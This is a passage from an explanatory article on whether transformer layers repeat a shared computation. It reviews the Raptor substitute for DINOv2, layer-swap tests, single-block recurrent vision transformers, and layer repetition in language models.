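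The hypothesis sets no upper limit on ε, so any network satisfies it if ε is large enough. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how closely the blocks match the original.

### Dividing the layers into phases

Jacobs and colleagues first compare the network's states at different depths by averaging the cosine similarity between each token's state after one layer and its state after another. In many vision transformers, they find a few groups of consecutive layers with similar states, and they call these groups phases.

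Two layers can produce similar states without computing similar functions, as Jacobs and colleagues point out. A transformer layer adds its result to the state it received, so neighbouring states are similar whatever the layer does. If a token's vector has length 10 and a layer adds a perpendicular change of length 2, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is still 0.98.

The method places the boundaries by scoring each run of consecutive layers and choosing the division with the highest total score. A run's score is the average similarity of all pairs of layers within it, including each layer paired with itself, which has a similarity of 1. Suppose there are four layers, where layers 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.9, layers 3 and 4 also have 0.9, and all other pairs have 0.3. Dividing them in the middle gives 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.90, while separating layer 1 from the rest gives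 1 + 0.67 = 1.67. Jacobs and colleagues call this a max-cut method. A standard algorithm finds the best division quickly, even in deep networks.

They applied the method to DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer trained on unlabelled photographs. When set to find two phases in the 12-layer version, the method placed the boundary after layer 7. When set to find three, it divided the network into layers 1–7, 8–10 and 11–12. The method always returns as many phases as the analyst requests, so the division alone is not evidence that the network has phases.

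### Training the substitute

Jacobs and colleagues call their substitute Raptor. It has one block for each phase, and they train it in two stages:

1. Train each block separately on its own phase. At first, part of the training gives the block the original network's correct state and asks for the next one. The rest makes the block continue from its own earlier predictions, and this gradually takes over completely.
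2. Connect the blocks and train them together to reproduce all 12 states, with each block working from the substitute's own predictions.

The repeated-block model must be trained on its own predictions, because small errors build up from step to step. A three-block version trained only on correct states reached 3.9% accuracy on ImageNet. Adding training on its own predictions raised this to 72.7%, and the full procedure reached 83.0%.

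Each block also receives the number of the layer it is replacing, and a small network converts this number into factors that rescale parts of the block's output, so the block behaves slightly differently each time it runs. This adds about 40,000 values to a block of roughly 7 million weights. In the experiments that added one component at a time, the rescaling raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, so most of the performance doesn't depend on it.

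The table compares Raptor with two sizes of DINOv2. For each task, Jacobs and colleagues froze the network and trained a simple output layer on its final state. When this layer is a linear classifier, it is called a linear probe. The segmentation score measures how well predicted regions overlap with the correct ones. The last column is the error in estimating distances from the camera, so lower is better.

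| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score | Distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raptor, 2 blocks | 81.2% | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Raptor, 3 blocks | 83.0% | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Raptor, 4 blocks | 83.2% | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| DINOv2, small | 80.9% | 44.6 | 0.600 |
| DINOv2, base (the original) | 84.5% | 47.5 | 0.578 |

Two blocks therefore recover 96% of the original's ImageNet accuracy, and three recover 98%. The results are worse on the other two tasks, which need detail about every part of the image. Two blocks recover only 83% of the segmentation score, and even four blocks do worse than the small DINOv2 on both tasks.

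Raptor's internal states also match the original's less closely than the accuracy suggests. Their cosine similarity was mostly above 0.7. At 0.7, even the best rescaling of one state leaves about half of the other's squared length unexplained.

Jacobs and colleagues argue that block recurrence gives a network a short description without making it slower to run. They prove a bound on Levin complexity, which adds the length of a program to the logarithm of its running time. The proof assumes that the blocks reproduce the network exactly (ε = 0). Raptor's blocks don't reproduce DINOv2 exactly, so an exact description of DINOv2 would also have to include the blocks' errors.

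### Do the phases matter, and where do they come from?

To test the choice of boundaries, Jacobs and colleagues trained substitutes for a vision transformer that classified CIFAR-100 images with 90.7% accuracy. They compared the max-cut division with ten random divisions into groups of consecutive layers and ten that mixed layers from different depths. A two-block substitute based on the max-cut division came close to the original, and max-cut divisions were often more than one standard deviation better than the random ones.

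This is modest support for the phases. There are only 11 ways to divide 12 layers into two consecutive groups, and if the results follow a bell curve, about one random division in six will be more than one standard deviation above average. The comparison suggests that similarity between states helps locate the boundaries, but not that the chosen boundaries are the only right ones.

Training can encourage the phases. In stochastic depth, a common technique, each layer is skipped at random with some probability, so the other layers have to work without it. Jacobs and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 with different skipping probabilities. With more skipping, the states at different depths became more similar and a three-block Raptor reproduced them better. Both the networks and their substitutes also became more accurate. Training was abnormal at probabilities of 0.7 and above, so they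 left those networks out of the comparison.

In one of their controls, Raptor reproduced the states of untrained networks better than those of trained ones, which complicates the hypothesis. The layers of an untrained network have independent random weights, so none is a copy of another. A close fit can therefore result from the transformer's design, without any repetition from training. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the phases reflect both the design and what the network has learned.

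### A substitute can repeat what the original does not

Raptor shows that a short, repetitive program can approximate DINOv2. It doesn't follow that DINOv2's own layers repeat a function.

Training Raptor on every intermediate state partly addresses the problem that a model can match another's outputs without matching its mechanism. In *One Block, Multiple Depths*, Bulat, Ouali and Tzimiropoulos (2026) trained a single block, applied 12 times, to match only DINOv2's final state. It reached 79.4% on ImageNet, not far below the two-block Raptor, but its later steps resembled DINOv2's seventh layer more than any layer after the seventh. Raptor's states do follow DINOv2's layer by layer, though Bulat and colleagues note that this is expected because Raptor was trained on those states.

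Even a perfect match at every layer would not prove that the layers are copies. Suppose a network's first layer adds 1, its second adds 3, and every input is between 0 and 0.9. A block that adds 1 to numbers below 1 and 3 to all others, run twice, reproduces the output of both layers exactly. One block can combine two different functions in this way because the state it receives indicates which step it is on. Raptor's blocks could do this even more easily, since they also receive the layer number.

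The swap test addresses this problem because it uses DINOv2's own layers and needs no training. Jacobs and colleagues replaced one, two or three layers with other layers from the same network. Accuracy fell sharply when the replacement came from a different phase, but not when it came from the same phase. In the example above, replacing the second layer with the first would give x + 2 instead of x + 4, so the test would reveal the difference.

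This is the best evidence that layers within a phase do similar work, but it has other possible explanations. If a layer makes only a small change to the state, replacing it with another such layer may do little harm, even if the two changes have nothing in common. Comparing the swap with deleting the layer would help rule this out. The collapse when layers are swapped between phases may also have another cause. Token vectors grow longer with depth, so a late layer may add a change that is far too large for an early state, even if its function is otherwise similar.

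As with the two adders, a more direct test would be to give two layers the same inputs and compare their effects, then their weights. All layers read and write the same list of numbers for each token, so only the neurons inside each layer's fully connected part need matching. *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers* (2025) reorders these neurons to align them before merging the fully connected parts of different layers.

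So far, the method has found approximate repetition along the network's depth, but we don't yet know whether the repeated layers are copies of the same computation. The phases are also not modules, because each one depends on the output of the one before it.

### One block for the whole network

Other researchers have trained vision transformers that repeat a single block from the start of training. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues, 2026) compares such networks with ordinary ones that run the same number of layers. Bulat and colleagues made the same comparison with a different training recipe. The table shows ImageNet accuracy.

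| Width of network | Study | One repeated block | Separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Byra and colleagues | 68.1% | 78.2% |
| Base | Byra and colleagues | 77.9% | 78.9% |
| Large | Byra and colleagues | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Small | Bulat and colleagues | 70.6% | 79.9% |
| Base | Bulat and colleagues | 76.4% | 82.8% |
| Large | Bulat and colleagues | 78.3% | 84.1% |

Byra and colleagues conclude that a single block can do most of what separate layers do if it is wide enough. Their large single-block network has 14.6 million weights, compared with 304 million in the ordinary one. But their ordinary networks were weaker than those of Bulat and colleagues, whose recipe left a gap of about six percentage points at the two larger sizes. Separate layers may be more useful than Byra and colleagues' results suggest if training makes full use of them.

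Because the block is the same at every step, Byra and colleagues could follow its parts from step to step. Attention picked out the main object best around the middle steps, while classification accuracy stayed low for about six steps and then rose sharply. They also split one of the attention matrices into rank-one pieces and removed 60% of them. Accuracy was about 54% when they chose the remaining pieces separately for each step, but only about 23% when they kept the same pieces throughout, so the block uses the same weights differently at different steps.

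An analyst learns less from finding a repeated block than from finding a convolutional filter. Once they know what a filter detects, they know what it does at every position. But a transformer block has millions of weights, and its effect depends on the state it receives. If the same block runs seven times, the analyst has fewer distinct weights to study but may still have to work out what happens at each step.

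The number of repetitions matters too. In *Training Crossroads for Recurrent Vision Transformers*, Gruszczynski, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026) trained a single block to classify CIFAR-100 images in 12 steps. Its accuracy was 65.8% after 12 steps but fell to 2.9% when they ran it for 60. The block had learned a computation of a fixed length rather than an improvement it could keep applying.

Bulat and colleagues then allowed the block to change with depth. Their network uses the same attention weights at every step, but stores several versions of the fully connected part, which they call experts. At step t, it runs a weighted average of them:

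W_t = g_{t,1}W₁ + g_{t,2}W₂ + … + g_{t,E}W_E

Here E is the number of experts. The mixing weights g are positive, add up to 1 and depend only on the step, not on the image.

Trained to match only DINOv2's final state, the network reached 82.2% on ImageNet with two experts, 83.5% with four and 83.9% with eight, compared with 84.5% for DINOv2 itself. The gap was wider in segmentation, where the network scored 45.8 with eight experts and DINOv2 scored 47.5. Adding experts brings the network closer to DINOv2's accuracy but reduces the repetition in its fully connected part. With eight experts, it has two thirds as many separate versions of that part as the 12 in an ordinary network.

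The mixing weights provide some independent support for phases. The depth of the network divided into a few consecutive stretches, each dominated by a different expert, although training did not specify where the stretches should begin or end. The order of the experts also mattered. When Bulat and colleagues reassigned the mixing weights of the four-expert network to the wrong experts, its similarity to DINOv2's final state fell from 0.79 to 0.21 on average.

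In networks trained from scratch on labelled images, four experts reached 83.0% accuracy at the base size, slightly more than separate layers did. So repetition need not make a network less accurate. It is harder to make a network with repeated blocks imitate an existing network whose layers each have their own weights.

### Repeated layers in language models

Language models have similar stretches of layers. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) repeated or skipped every run of consecutive layers in the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B, without retraining it. Running layers 18–22 twice improved its accuracy on a set of exam questions. Accuracy collapsed when the repeated or skipped run crossed a boundary at layer 6, where the similarity between layers also changed sharply.

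A 36-layer model has 666 such runs, so the best result may be partly due to luck. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) also reports modest but consistent gains from repeating a chosen range of layers in pretrained models. But when Westerhoff and colleagues searched for combinations of skipped and repeated layers that corrected a model's answer to a single question, they found that undoing just one of the changes usually brought the error back. If repetition simply gave the model more of a generally useful computation, one would expect the corrections to be less fragile.

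*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) compares a shallow model with a deeper one from the same family. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the deeper model's states from the shallow model's, and found the best matches between layers at the same relative depth. They conclude that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

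They also found that layers in the second half of a model mostly make small adjustments that matter for the output but depend little on each other. This may also explain why a network can tolerate having its layers reordered. If one layer adds 2 to the first number in a list and another adds 3 to the second number, their order makes no difference, even though the layers are not copies of each other.

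*From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) tested language models whose repetition was known. One model ran the same four layers six times. Another, a "depth-grown" model, started shallow and gained layers during training. These new layers began as copies of its middle layers and could then change. Both were compared with an ordinary model that had 24 separate layers.

Swapping two layers in the middle damaged the four-layer loop much more than it damaged the ordinary model. The loop runs its layers in the order ABCDABCD, so swapping B and C breaks the sequence even though the model contains exact repetition. Tolerance of such a swap is therefore an unreliable sign of repeated functions. Jacobs and colleagues used a somewhat different test, replacing one layer with another instead of exchanging two.

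The loop also shows a limitation of Raptor, which searches only for one layer repeated several times before the next begins, as in AAABBB. *Block Recursive Transformers for Structured Parameter Sharing* (2026) describes a family of language models that includes both patterns, as well as intermediate ones that repeat one short sequence of layers before moving on to the next, as in ABABCDCD. A search for repetition in a finished network would have to consider all these patterns.

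Repeating a block of four middle layers distinguished Kapl and colleagues' models more clearly. It increased the depth-grown models' accuracy on a word-copying task by up to a factor of two, but rarely helped the ordinary model. In the depth-grown and looped models, the size of attention's contribution to the state also followed a pattern that repeated every four layers. An analyst can check a test against these models because their history of copying is known, unlike DINOv2's. Compared with them, the ordinary language model showed little sign of a repeated block.

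Repetition also lowers performance in language models. On questions that require stored knowledge, the four-layer loop scored 15.1, while the ordinary model of the same depth scored 18.6. Separate layers have more room for facts, although the two-step questions discussed earlier suggest that a transformer may have to store some facts twice. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) gives pretrained language models a repeated middle block, but it keeps separate layers at the beginning and end and retrains the result. As with Raptor, success shows that training can turn the original into a repetitive network, but it doesn't show that the original was already repetitive.
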